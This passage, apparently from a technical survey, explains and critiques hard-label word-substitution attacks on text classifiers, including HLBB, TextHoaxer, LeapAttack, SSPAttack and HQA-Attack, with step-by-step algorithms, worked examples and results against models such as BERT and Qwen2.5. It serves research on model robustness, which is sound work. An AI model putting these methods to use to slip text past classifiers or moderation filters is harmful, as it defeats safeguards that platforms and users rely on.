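Later papers make two objections to this design. The first, from Ye and colleagues in *TextHoaxer*, is that the attacker uses queries to repeat the same operation for different candidates. The published algorithm supports this objection. In the first generation, each parent differs from the restored text in at most one position, so crossing two parents can give only four texts: the restored text, the two parents, and one that combines both changes. The attacker already knows the labels of the first three, but still requests 29 labels. Storing the labels would reduce this to a single query and would also avoid repeated queries in later generations. The attacker could therefore avoid part of the waste while keeping the population.

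The other objection, which Ye and colleagues make in *LeapAttack*, is that a bad substitution can survive from generation to generation because new candidates come from old ones. With 13 changed positions, a child in the first generation still has the random starting synonym at 11 or more of them before it mutates. Mutation can replace any of these, but only one per child per generation, so bad synonyms disappear slowly. Some may never disappear if removing them requires changing two words together. *HQA-Attack* also criticises HLBB for falling into local optima, as do Guo and colleagues, although the toy example suggests that using a population partly remedies this problem.

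Yu and colleagues tested how much population size matters by attacking BERT on IMDB with populations of 4 and 30 and 2,000 queries per text. They included two soft-label attacks: the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues and PSO (particle swarm optimisation), which is also population-based.

| Attack | Success rate, population 4 | Success rate, population 30 | Words changed, population 4 | Words changed, population 30 |
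|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label genetic attack | 88.2% | 35.5% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| PSO | 75.6% | 47.3% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| HLBB | 65.3% | 77.0% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| TextHacker | 81.5% | 80.6% | 3.4% | 4.7% |

The large population badly hurts the two soft-label attacks, which must find their first adversarial example during the search and run out of queries. By contrast, shrinking HLBB's population lowers its success rate by almost 12 percentage points and barely affects the number of changed words, so the test gives no evidence that HLBB would do better with fewer candidates on a tight query budget.

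This result is hard to explain, though. The population size does not affect the random start, and restoration alone brings the share of changed words in the average IMDB review far below the 25% that Yu and colleagues allow. HLBB should therefore lose few successes with a smaller population. Yu and colleagues explain the soft-label results but not this drop.

The test conditions also helped large populations. Yu and colleagues allow four synonyms per word, so an HLBB mutation takes at most five queries and a full generation of 30 takes about 174. Their budget covers 11 such generations. With 50-word synonym sets, it would cover little more than one, and the case against a population of 30 would be much stronger.

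The results for TextHacker also favour keeping more than one candidate. With a population of one, the attack left a high share of words changed. The share fell as the population grew to four, then rose again with larger populations because each extra candidate used queries that could have gone to further generations.

Yu and colleagues also put HLBB's operators into TextHacker one at a time, with the same victim model, dataset and budget. HLBB's crossover raised the share of changed words only from 3.4% to 3.7%, while its mutation raised it to 6.1%. This suggests mutation is the weaker part of HLBB, which fits with its share of the queries. However, Yu and colleagues describe HLBB's mutation as random synonym substitution, whereas Maheshwary and colleagues try the whole synonym set and keep the best word. If the experiment used random substitution, it tested a step that is cruder and uses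 fewer queries than the one in the 2021 attack.

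## Estimating directions in word-embedding space with TextHoaxer and LeapAttack

In HLBB, the attacker learns about one synonym at a time. If "superb" keeps the label flipped, the attacker infers nothing about other words, even its nearest neighbors in the embedding space that supplied the synonym sets. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, use the words' positions in that space. The attacker keeps one altered text instead of a population, estimates which direction in the space leads to better substitutes, and looks for a synonym in that direction.

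### A matrix of difference vectors

Both attacks begin with a random adversarial example, as HLBB does, and describe it by how far each word has moved. Write eᵢ for the counter-fitted vector of the i-th original word and eᵢ' for the vector of the word now in its place. The difference vector is

pᵢ = eᵢ' − eᵢ

and the perturbation matrix P has one such vector for each word in the text. In the toy example, restoration turned "A great film with a moving story" into "A tremendous flick with a moving story". Its matrix has seven rows. The second is the vector of "tremendous" minus that of "great", the third is "flick" minus "film", and the other five are all zeros because those words haven't changed. With 300-dimensional vectors, that makes 2,100 numbers.

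Every altered version of a text has a matrix of the same shape, so an attacker can add, subtract and scale these matrices, which is impossible with words. The length of a row also roughly measures how much a swap changes the meaning, because counter-fitting puts synonyms close together.

Converting a matrix back to a text is harder. With 50 synonyms per word, each position allows only 51 points in the space, counting the original word. If the attacker shifts a row slightly, the new row almost certainly won't match any word's embedding.

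### Why image attacks don't carry over

Estimating a direction from labels alone comes from attacks on image classifiers. *LeapAttack* discusses two of these. In Sign-OPT, the attacker searches for the direction in pixel space that leads to the misclassified picture most like the original. In HopSkipJumpAttack, the attacker moves a misclassified picture to the decision boundary by binary search, then tries small random changes to it and gets a label for each. The attacker reverses the changes that don't keep the picture misclassified and averages them with the rest. The average approximates the gradient, which here is the direction that leads away from the correct label fastest.

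This works because almost any small change to a picture gives another picture. Text lacks this property, so binary search has no halfway text to test. Random directions mostly lead to points that aren't words, so the attacker can't ask for their labels. Even a perfect gradient estimate, added to a word's vector, gives a point that isn't a word.

TextHoaxer and LeapAttack replace these steps differently:

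| Step | HopSkipJumpAttack (images) | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get near the boundary | Binary search | Insert substitutes until the label flips | Restore original words |
| Choose directions to test | At random | At random, then take the nearest synonyms | From the current word to real synonyms |
| Score each direction by | Label | Change in similarity | Label |
| Move | Add the estimate to the picture | Add the estimate, then take the nearest synonyms | Take the synonym that best matches the estimate |

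### TextHoaxer's loss

In *TextHoaxer*, Ye and colleagues look for the matrix P that minimises

L(P) = −λ₁ Sim(x, x') + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|, subject to f(x') ≠ f(x),

where x' is the text that P stands for. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts, as scored by the sentence encoder. The second adds up the squared lengths of the difference vectors, so a substitute twice as far from the original word costs four times as much. The third is a sparsity term, which is meant to keep the number of changed words low. In the experiments, λ₁ is 1 and the other two are 0.1, so similarity counts for most.

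Ye and colleagues add the last two terms because raising only similarity may shift every row of P. Most words in the text would then change, including unimportant ones that the random start had not changed.

TextHoaxer computes the sparsity term by splitting each difference vector into a magnitude and a direction, pᵢ = γᵢρᵢ, and penalising the magnitudes γᵢ. It alternates between updating the directions and updating the magnitudes, starting with the directions and holding the other set fixed each time.

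### One TextHoaxer update

To update the directions, the attacker probes the space around the current text:

1. The attacker draws a random matrix U from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and computes V = P + βU, with β = 0.5.
2. The attacker turns V into a text. Starting from the original, they replace words in order of the length of their rows in V, longest first. Each replacement is the synonym nearest to eᵢ + vᵢ. They stop as soon as the label flips, which gives a misclassified text v'.
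3. The attacker compares the similarity of v' with that of the current text x' and computes, for each word, gᵢ = −[(Sim(x, v') − Sim(x, x')) ÷ β] uᵢ.
4. The attacker updates each difference vector: pᵢ ← pᵢ − 0.3 (gᵢ + 2λ₂pᵢ).

The 2λ₂pᵢ in the last step is the slope of the squared-length penalty, which always pulls towards the original word.

Suppose the current text has a similarity of 0.70 and the probe has 0.75. The improvement of 0.05, divided by β, is 0.1, so gᵢ = −0.1uᵢ and the update is

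pᵢ ← pᵢ + 0.03uᵢ − 0.06pᵢ = 0.94pᵢ + 0.03uᵢ.

The attacker shortens every difference vector by 6% and moves it slightly towards the probe. If the similarity had fallen by 0.05 instead, the second part of this update would change sign, and the attacker would move each vector away from the probe.

This calculation estimates the slope of similarity. The victim model's label acts only as a constraint. It determines when the attacker stops inserting words in step 2, but it doesn't appear in the formula for gᵢ. Every probe in the formula is already misclassified, so the estimate contains no information about which direction leads further from the correct label.

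Similarity also changes in jumps as P shifts, because a small shift usually leaves the nearest synonyms, and therefore the text, the same. The probe has to be big enough to swap some words, or the measured slope will be zero. Ye and colleagues keep β and the step size of 0.3 relatively large so that the search takes large steps.

To update the magnitudes, the attacker estimates how much each word matters to similarity by removing it from the text, which requires no queries. A threshold function then adds a term that shrinks each magnitude towards zero. With the published settings, every magnitude γᵢ starts at 0.3, so this term is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The step size is 0.05, so each magnitude falls by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in the first round, before any effect from similarity.

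As printed, this rule can't quite do what Ye and colleagues want, because the sparsity term stops shrinking a magnitude at 0.1 instead of taking it to zero. Ordinary soft thresholding applies the function to the magnitude itself, which sets small values to exactly zero. In TextHoaxer, original words probably return mainly through the nearest-synonym step, which restores the original word when the difference vector is so short that eᵢ + pᵢ lies closer to that word than to any synonym.

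### LeapAttack's estimate from real synonyms

In the *LeapAttack* paper, Ye and colleagues object that TextHoaxer's probes are "virtual" directions. The attacker draws a direction at random and only then finds out which synonym it leads to. Many directions may lead to the same few synonyms, while others in the set are never reached. Ye and colleagues therefore take their directions from the synonyms themselves.

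LeapAttack also changes what the slope measures. The attacker wants the gradient of

Q(x') = F_y'(x') − F_y(x'),

where F_y is again the score for the correct label and F_y' is the score for the wrong label that the model now gives. The attacker can't see either score, only whether Q is positive, which means that the text is still misclassified.

Each round begins with the restoration step, which brings the text close to the boundary. The attacker then does the following at each position that still holds a substitute:

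1. Draw a random word from the synonym set, put it in place of the current substitute, and record the difference vector d from the current substitute to the new word.
2. Ask for a label. The score μ is +1 if the text is still misclassified and −1 if the correct label comes back.
3. Repeat until k words have been tried. Ye and colleagues use k = 5.
4. Subtract the mean score μ̄ from each score and add up the weighted difference vectors:

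g = [1 ÷ (k − 1)] Σ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ

The attacker then chooses the synonym whose difference vector has the highest cosine similarity with g. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it doesn't matter that no synonym lies exactly where g points. The attacker can choose a synonym other than the five tested words.

Suppose three of the five words score +1 and two score −1. The mean is 0.2. Subtracting it gives 0.8 for each success and −1.2 for each failure, and dividing by four gives weights of 0.2 and −0.3. These weights add up to zero, since 3 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.3. The estimate is therefore

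g = 0.6 × (average vector of the successes − average vector of the failures).

The same holds for any other split, with a different number in place of 0.6. So the "gradient" points from the centre of the words that failed to the centre of those that worked, and the attacker picks the synonym whose direction from the current word is closest to it.

Dividing by k − 1 is meant to make the estimate unbiased, as in HopSkipJumpAttack. But HopSkipJumpAttack samples directions evenly around an image. Synonyms lie unevenly around a word, so the estimate is biased towards the directions in which they spread out most.

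### The worked example continued

In "A tremendous flick with a moving story", the attacker first tests five synonyms for "great" while leaving "flick" in place. The word vectors in this example have only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short.

| Synonym | Label | Score | Difference from "tremendous" | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | negative | +1 | (1, 1) | 0.32 |
| good | negative | +1 | (2, 0) | 0.89 |
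| nice | negative | +1 | (3, −1) | 0.99 |
| wonderful | positive | −1 | (−1, 1) | −0.95 |
| magnificent | positive | −1 | (−1, 2) | −0.80 |
| fine | not tested | – | (2, −1) | 1.00 |

The successes add up to (6, 0) and the failures to (−2, 3), so g = 0.2 × (6, 0) − 0.3 × (−2, 3) = (1.8, −0.9). The best match is "fine", which the attacker hasn't tested.

The attacker also tests five synonyms for "film" and picks one, say "movie". They then go back to the original text and insert the chosen words one at a time until the label flips. The classifier already labels "A fine film with a moving story" as negative, so they stop before using "movie", and the text has one changed word instead of two.

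This round took 11 queries, ten for the tests and one for the new text. Two full mutations in HLBB would take up to 102 queries.

### Why the estimate needs the boundary

If all five words get the same score, the mean equals that score and every weight is zero. The attacker has used five queries, learned nothing about direction, and keeps the current substitute. Far from the boundary, this is the usual result. For example, if 99% of the synonyms at a position would keep the text misclassified, five randomly chosen synonyms all get the same score 95% of the time. This probability falls to 59% if the share is 90%, and to 6% if it is 50%.

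The restoration step makes disagreement between the tests more likely. At most of the positions that still hold a substitute, putting the original word back would restore the correct label. Synonyms close to the original will often restore it too, while others won't, so the tests give both scores.

TextHoaxer doesn't depend on this, because similarity scores vary everywhere. A TextHoaxer probe can improve the estimate even if no synonym at that position affects the label.

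LeapAttack estimates which direction leads to firmer misclassification, rather than to closer synonyms, so the words in that direction may not suit the text. Similarity improves indirectly, because a substitute that does more to flip the label lets the attacker undo or avoid other changes. After at most 100 rounds, the attacker returns the adversarial example most similar to the original text.

The entailment results fit this difference. In the LeapAttack experiments with BERT as the victim, TextHoaxer achieved higher similarity on all three entailment datasets (38.9% against 36.2% on SNLI, for example), while LeapAttack changed fewer words on all three (15.9% against 16.4% on SNLI). On classification, LeapAttack did better on both measures. Classification texts are longer and leave more words to restore, so a stronger substitute in one position can let the attacker restore more original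 words elsewhere. In an eight-word hypothesis with one changed word, the attacker gains mostly by finding a closer synonym.

### What the gradient adds

Ye and colleagues tested two reduced versions of LeapAttack against WordCNN. One skips the estimate and picks a random synonym after the boundary step. The other, discussed in the section on restoration, keeps the estimate but skips the boundary step.

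| Dataset | Words changed: full attack | Without gradient | Without boundary step | Similarity: full attack | Without gradient | Without boundary step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10.7% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 68.6% | 62.2% | 63.5% |
| AG News | 9.0% | 13.3% | 15.5% | 78.9% | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| Yahoo | 5.6% | 8.4% | 10.9% | 78.2% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Yelp | 5.8% | 9.0% | 18.3% | 86.2% | 78.3% | 59.4% |
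| IMDB | 2.9% | 4.5% | 13.6% | 92.9% | 89.1% | 69.1% |

Using the gradient reduces the number of changed words by about a third on four datasets and by about a sixth on MR. For an IMDB review of average length, this means about six changed words instead of ten.

The boundary step matters more on every dataset except MR, where the two versions are nearly equal. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the gradient becoming inaccurate away from the boundary. The gradient probably does become inaccurate there, for the reason given above, but the ablation can't show how much that affects the results, because the boundary step also removes changes. An attack without that step would leave more changed words even if its gradient were perfect.

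The comparison with the version that doesn't use the gradient is also hard to interpret, because Ye and colleagues don't report how many queries each version used. Estimating the gradient takes five queries per changed word in each round, while picking a random synonym takes none. With the same number of queries, the random version could run for more rounds and might close some of the gap.

### Are the estimates too noisy?

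*HQA-Attack* calls gradient estimation in these attacks unreliable and says inaccurate estimates waste queries. Guo and colleagues describe LeapAttack as a remedy for TextHoaxer's inaccurate estimates, but list both among the greedy methods that use queries inefficiently. *LimeAttack* likewise says these methods often need many queries to lower the perturbation rate.

Both methods' estimates are likely to be noisy because the embedding space has so many dimensions. The perturbation matrix of a 20-word review has 6,000 numbers, and TextHoaxer estimates a slope from one random direction at a time. A random direction is almost at right angles to the best one, with a typical cosine of about 0.01, so a single update does little and the attacker needs many of them before the errors average out. LeapAttack handles each word separately, which reduces the problem to 300 dimensions, but the differences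 among five tested words span at most four of them, so the estimate contains no information about the other 296.

An attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient, though. They only need one good enough to pick a useful word from a set of 50. Whether LeapAttack's estimate meets this lower standard is easy to check by testing more synonyms per position, which should make it less noisy. Ye and colleagues did this against WordLSTM:

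| Synonyms tested per position | MR | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.8% | 11.0% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 11.1% | 11.4% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 11.6% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The percentage of words changed barely varies with the number of tests, and on all five datasets it is slightly lower with three tests than with ten. Similarity hardly changes either. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is stable. It also counts against the idea that noise limits LeapAttack, since more than tripling the number of tests brought no improvement. An attacker could apparently save two-fifths of the queries spent on estimation by testing three synonyms instead of five.

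But if a better estimate doesn't help, it is less clear why the gradient helps at all. One possible explanation is that the attacker mostly chooses synonyms they have just tested. The estimate is a weighted sum of the tested words' vectors, with positive weights on the words that kept the label flipped. Unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so those words will tend to match the estimate better than untested words do. (The toy example has only two dimensions, so it probably makes finding a good untested word look easier than it is.) The gradient would then beat random choice because the chosen word had already been tested, and the direction would matter little. The published ablation can't test this explanation because it lacks a version in which the attacker chooses at random among the tested synonyms that kept the label flipped.

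The complaint about wasted queries has better support, at least on tight budgets. These are the shares of words changed when Guo and colleagues attacked BERT:

| Dataset | Queries per text | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 21.6% | 23.6% |
| MR | 150 | 15.8% | 14.7% |
| AG News | 100 | 25.4% | 31.8% |
| AG News | 300 | 17.7% | 15.8% |
| IMDB | 400 | 14.1% | 19.9% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 8.8% | 9.3% |

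TextHoaxer does better on the smallest budgets, but LeapAttack catches up with or overtakes it as the budget grows. This is probably because LeapAttack has to restore words and then test five synonyms at every remaining position before making a single replacement, which can use up much of a small budget on a long review. When both attacks ran until they stopped improving, LeapAttack's final texts had fewer changed words on all five classification datasets.

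So it isn't clear that directions from real synonyms are always better than random ones. Experiments by Chen and colleagues also leave this uncertain. They allowed 1,000 queries per text and counted an adversarial example only if it changed at most 10% of the words and had a similarity of at least 0.9. TextHoaxer had the higher success rate in nine of 12 comparisons on WordCNN, WordLSTM and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), but LeapAttack had the higher rate in all eight comparisons on the language model Qwen2.5. The strict similarity requirement may favour TextHoaxer, which optimises similarity directly, but that doesn't explain the results on Qwen2.5.

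### Positions that never reopen

Guo and colleagues also object that existing attacks can change fewer and fewer positions as they proceed, which can put good solutions out of reach. This is true of LeapAttack, because its estimate for an unchanged word is zero by definition. Once the attacker restores a word, it stays restored for the rest of the attack, as in HLBB. Suppose the best single change in a review is to replace "moving", but the attacker restores that word in the first round because the substitutes for "great" and "film" still flip the label. Later rounds will not try replacing "moving" again.

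The objection applies less to TextHoaxer. In its published formulas, the random matrix U has a row for every word, so a probe can also change words that are currently unchanged. This makes the search space much larger, and the squared-length and sparsity terms then have to discourage the extra changes.

Both attacks are less likely to get stuck in local optima than a search that accepts only improvements. In each round of LeapAttack, the attacker moves on to the new text even if it is less similar to the original than the last one, and records the best text so far. This allows the step from "superb" to the less similar "fine" that the toy example needed, though the estimate may not lead to it.

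### Combining searches in HyGloadAttack

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) continue this line of work in *HyGloadAttack* with what they call hybrid optimisation. According to Liang and colleagues, the attack uses perturbation matrices within a hybrid framework to avoid getting stuck in local optima. Like TextHoaxer, it starts from a heavily altered text and refines it step by step towards the decision boundary.

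A hybrid attack can help because different searches get stuck in different places. An estimated direction is useful when neighbouring words have similar effects on the victim model, but not when all the tested words give the same label or when the only improvement requires changing two words at once. In those cases, a second kind of search can take over, and the first can then continue from the result.

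Liang and colleagues compared HyGloadAttack with the two older attacks on a budget of 100 queries per text. Against BERT, the figures were:

| Dataset | Success rate: TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HyGloadAttack | Words changed: TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HyGloadAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5.8% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Yahoo | 29.6% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
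| MR | 37.0% | 37.6% | 41.3% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| SNLI | 23.6% | 24.4% | 25.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 46.8% | 45.9% | 54.0% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 7.5% |

HyGloadAttack succeeded more often on all five, but on most of them it changed slightly more words than TextHoaxer did. The average perturbation rates cover only successful attacks, and texts that the other two attacks failed on may need more changes. HyGloadAttack's higher rates therefore don't necessarily mean that it is worse at removing changes.

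HyGloadAttack's advantage over LeapAttack is fairly consistent across victim models. In the main classification results, which cover six models and five datasets, HyGloadAttack had the higher success rate in 23 of 30 comparisons. Four of the seven exceptions involve Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning. On Yahoo questions, for instance, HyGloadAttack fooled that model 83.7% of the time and LeapAttack 92.8%.

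HyGloadAttack's lead at 100 queries more likely comes from faster early progress than from escaping local optima. An attack usually gets stuck only after it has used up the easy improvements, which takes more than 100 queries on most of these texts. LeapAttack needed 750 queries per text to converge on MR, which has some of the shortest texts, and 2,908 on Yelp. Comparing the attacks after each had stopped improving would better test whether the hybrid escapes local optima.

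## Searching from an intermediate synonym in SSPAttack and HQA-Attack

In HLBB, the attacker finds a better synonym by testing the whole set, which takes about 50 queries per position. In LeapAttack, the attacker tests five synonyms and then relies on an estimated direction. SSPAttack and HQA-Attack, both published in 2023, combine the two ideas. The attacker tests five random synonyms, picks one that keeps the label flipped, and searches the rest of the set from there. *SSPAttack* calls this intermediate word an anchor, and *HQA-Attack* calls it a transition word. Eight of the nine authors of *SSPAttack* also wrote *HQA-Attack*.

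Both attacks keep a single altered text. In each round, the attacker restores original words and looks for a better substitute at each position that is still changed. The attacker then rebuilds the text from the original, inserting the new substitutes one at a time until the label flips.

### SSPAttack's anchor

After restoration, a round of SSPAttack works as follows:

1. The attacker draws an order for the changed positions. The probability of drawing position i is exp(dᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(dⱼ), where dᵢ is the squared distance between the counter-fitted vectors of the original word and its substitute.
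2. At the first position, the attacker tries five random synonyms and asks for a label each time. The anchor is the one most similar to the original word among those that keep the text misclassified.
3. The attacker lists every synonym that is at least as similar to the anchor as to the original word. They try these words in order of similarity to the original word, most similar first, and stop at the first that keeps the text misclassified.
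4. The attacker inserts this word into a copy of the original text. If the label flips, the round is over. If not, they go on to the next position.

The list in step 3 is based on a guess about where the decision boundary lies. The original word usually brings back the correct label and the anchor doesn't, so the boundary should lie between them. The attacker skips words on the original word's side of the midpoint because they will probably bring back the correct label too. The anchor is always on the list, so step 3 has at least one usable word.

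In the toy example, the attacker has "A tremendous flick with a moving story" and wants a better substitute for "great". Suppose "great" is at (0, 3) and "tremendous" is at (0, 0) in the two-dimensional space used for LeapAttack. The attacker draws "nice", "good", "fine", "wonderful" and "magnificent".

| Synonym | Label | Distance to "great" | Distance to "good" | Distance to "nice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
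| magnificent | positive | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| wonderful | positive | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| superb | not tested | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| tremendous | negative (current word) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| good | negative | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 |
| fine | negative | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| nice | negative | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0 |

The anchor is "good", the closest to "great" of the three words that work. The search discards "magnificent" and "wonderful" because they are closer to "great" than to "good". The closest word left is "superb", which keeps the label negative, and the search ends after six queries.

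Liu and colleagues describe choosing the most similar sampled word that works as the anchor, but their pseudocode takes the first one that works. If the attacker draws "nice" first and uses it as the anchor, it skips "superb" and "tremendous" because both are closer to "great" than to "nice". It then settles on "good", which is further from "great" than the word already in the text. A distant anchor moves the midpoint away from the original word and rules out more of the close synonyms.

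### Re-ranking after every restoration

HQA-Attack changes the restoration step first. Instead of ranking the original words once per round, as in HLBB, LeapAttack and SSPAttack, the attacker ranks them again after every restoration. Each time, they restore the word

w\* = argmax Sim(x, x'(wᵢ)) · C(x'(wᵢ)),

where x'(wᵢ) is the current text with the i-th original word back in place, and C is 1 if that text is still misclassified and 0 if it isn't. They stop when C is 0 for every remaining word.

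Since similarity takes no queries, the attacker can rank the candidates first and ask for labels from the top of the list, stopping at the first success. With m changed words, this takes m queries if the attacker never has to retry a word that has already failed. If the only success is always at the bottom of the list, it takes

m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1) ÷ 2 queries.

That is 8 to 36 queries for a short film review with eight random changes, but 67 to 2,278 for an IMDB review with 67 changes. Ranking once takes at most two queries per changed word, or 134 for the IMDB review. An attacker could reduce the number of queries re-ranking takes by not retrying words that have already failed, but might then miss one that has since become safe to restore.

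### The transition word and the updating direction

HQA-Attack also draws a random order for the changed positions, but from a different formula:

pᵢ = (2 − dᵢ) ÷ Σ (2 − dⱼ), where dᵢ is one minus the cosine between the two word vectors.

This reverses SSPAttack's preference. For two substitutes whose cosines with their original words are 0.9 and 0.5, HQA-Attack's attacker is 1.27 times as likely to draw the closer one first, while SSPAttack's is 2.2 times as likely to draw the more distant one first (assuming unit-length vectors). The order matters because the attacker stops inserting substitutes once the label flips, so positions late in the order often get their original words back. Both papers say that random sampling keeps the texts diverse, but that doesn't explain why their preferences differ. HQA-Attack's version seems more sensible, since it tends to keep the changes that reduce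 similarity the least.

At each position, the attacker then takes three steps:

1. They try r = 5 random synonyms of the original word. The transition word w̄ is the one that gives the highest sentence similarity while keeping the text misclassified.
2. They draw k = 5 words from the transition word's own synonym set and compute the similarity sⱼ that the text would have with each. With s̄ for the similarity with w̄ itself, the updating direction is u = Σ αⱼ(vⱼ − v̄), where v stands for a word vector and αⱼ = (sⱼ − s̄) ÷ Σ|sₗ − s̄|.
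3. They return to the original word's synonym set and choose the word whose difference from w̄ has the highest cosine with u, provided that it keeps the text misclassified.

Suppose the similarity is 0.70 with the transition word and 0.76, 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.67 with its five neighbours. The differences are 0.06, 0.02, 0, −0.01 and −0.03, and their absolute values sum to 0.12. The first neighbour therefore gets a weight of 0.5 and the last gets −0.25, so u points towards the first and away from the last.

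The second step uses only similarity, so it takes no queries. The attacker may not need to estimate a direction, since they could instead score all 50 candidate texts by similarity, as in HLBB, and query their labels starting with the most similar. Estimating the direction takes ten runs of the sentence encoder per position instead of 50, but it can't rank the candidates by similarity better than computing their similarity would.

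### How many queries does one position take?

The table gives the range for a position with 50 synonyms, before the attacker inserts the chosen word into the new text.

| Method | Fewest queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|
| Test every synonym, as in HLBB | 50 | 50 |
| Rank by similarity, stop at the first success | 1 | 50 |
| SSPAttack | 6 | 55 |
| HQA-Attack | 6 | 55 |

An attacker who stores labels can save up to five queries in the last two rows.

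*HQA-Attack* gives the worst-case number of queries for a whole text as O(n(r + C)), where n is the number of words and C is now the size of the synonym set. It then treats r and C as constants and simplifies this to O(n). But by that reasoning, testing every synonym also takes O(n) queries, and with r = 5 and C = 50 the worst case takes slightly more queries than testing every synonym would. The saving must therefore come from finding a suitable word early in the search.

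The number of queries depends on how many of the 50 synonyms keep the text misclassified. If half of them do and the ranking is no better than random, the attacker needs about two tries after the five-query sample, or about seven queries in all. If only five do, the attacker needs an average of 8.5 tries after the sample, or 13.5 queries in all, while the plain search in the second row needs an average of only 8.5 queries.

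So the anchor, which takes five queries, reduces the total only if it lets the attacker skip more than five words that would have failed. This could happen when the words nearest the original all bring back the correct label. If the 20 closest synonyms fail, for example, the plain search uses 20 queries on them and SSPAttack might use none. Neither paper tests the plain search, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in queries comes from the anchor and how much from stopping early.

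In Guo and colleagues' experiments, HQA-Attack performed poorly with small query budgets. With BERT as the victim model, it changed more words than TextHoaxer at all three budgets on Yelp and IMDB, and began to change fewer only at 100 queries on MR and 300 on AG News. This is plausible for long texts, where LeapAttack has the same problem. However, *HQA-Attack* reports that its method was ahead at every budget from 100 to 1,000. On IMDB with 1,000 queries, Guo and colleagues report that it changed 10.1% of the words, while *HQA-Attack* reports 3.6%. Guo and colleagues count the random start's queries toward the budget, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

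### When no sampled synonym works

Five random words may all bring back the correct label. The probability depends on how many of the 50 synonyms would keep the text misclassified:

| Synonyms that work | Chance that all five samples fail |
|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 3% |
| 10 of 50 | 31% |
| 5 of 50 | 58% |
| 2 of 50 | 81% |

The attacker is most likely to fail at the positions that matter most, where it needs an unusual word to keep the label flipped. In SSPAttack's pseudocode, the attacker then skips the position, leaving the original word in the new text. If the label depends on that position, the new text's label may never flip.

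The new text may also not be adversarial even when every position has a good substitute. The attacker tests each word with the old substitutes still in place elsewhere, so words that work separately may not work together. In the toy example, "superb" works alongside "flick", and "movie" works alongside "tremendous", but "A superb movie with a moving story" gets the positive label, as it did in the genetic search. SSPAttack's pseudocode still returns this text at the end of the round. The attack's final output is still adversarial because it is the best adversarial example from any round, but this round has produced nothing useful.

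HQA-Attack adds a repair step that puts old substitutes back one at a time while the new text is correctly classified, starting with the one that leaves the text most similar to the original. In this example, the result is "A tremendous movie with a moving story", which the classifier labels negative. The repair always succeeds because putting back all the old substitutes recreates the text from the start of the round, or a text with the same label-flipping words.

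In both attacks, if three attempts to improve the same text fail, the attacker goes back to the third or fourth most recent adversarial example and continues from there. This helps when the closest synonym at one position rules out a better combination, as "superb" does in the toy example.

### Does the direction matter?

The ablations in *HQA-Attack* suggest that searching from an intermediate synonym helps, but much of the attack's advantage comes from its other parts. One reduced version retains the restoration step and then picks a random synonym that keeps the text misclassified. Another test adds HQA-Attack's re-ranking to LeapAttack. All the results below are for WordCNN with 1,000 queries per text, and each cell gives the share of words changed, then the similarity.

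| Dataset | LeapAttack | LeapAttack with re-ranking | HQA-Attack, random working synonym | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.0% / 63.2% | 13.8% / 65.3% | 11.7% / 74.2% | 11.2% / 75.1% |
| AG News | 12.8% / 72.0% | 12.0% / 74.8% | 11.3% / 79.3% | 8.8% / 82.7% |
| Yahoo | 7.8% / 74.3% | 7.6% / 74.6% | 7.4% / 79.7% | 6.1% / 82.4% |
| Yelp | 8.8% / 80.1% | 8.1% / 81.5% | 7.9% / 85.2% | 6.3% / 87.8% |
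| IMDB | 3.9% / 89.7% | 3.8% / 90.8% | 3.9% / 92.2% | 3.3% / 93.1% |

The transition word and direction together reduce the number of changed words by 16% to 22% on four datasets, but by only 4% on MR. Re-ranking improves LeapAttack less, by at most 0.8 percentage points in words changed and 2.8 in similarity.

Surprisingly, the fourth column shows that even with random working synonyms, HQA-Attack achieves higher similarity than LeapAttack on all five datasets, by 11 points on MR. Re-ranking explains little of this advantage. The order of positions, the return to earlier texts, or more rounds for the same number of queries may explain the rest, but the paper doesn't test them separately. The LeapAttack baseline may also be weak. Ye and colleagues report that LeapAttack changed only 10.7% of the words on MR against WordCNN when it ran to convergence, and that convergence against BERT took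 an average of 750 queries.

Larger samples bring no clear benefit either. Against WordLSTM, raising r from 3 to 9 left similarity almost unchanged and slightly increased the share of changed words on all five datasets, for example from 11.3% to 11.7% on AG News. The paper says it uses r = 5 throughout, but on four of the datasets its main WordLSTM results match those for r = 3 almost exactly. Raising k from 5 to 15 made almost no difference, although the extra words take no queries. The synonym source mattered more on AG News, where taking synonyms from BERT instead of counter-fitted vectors raised the share of changed words from 8.8% to 10.8%. On Yelp, the share stayed about the same.

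### Clusters instead of random samples

Random sampling may draw five near-duplicates and miss a whole group of useful words. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient hard-label adversarial attacks against natural language processing models*, group similar candidates and test one from each group. They follow HQA-Attack's restoration step and then search each position as follows:

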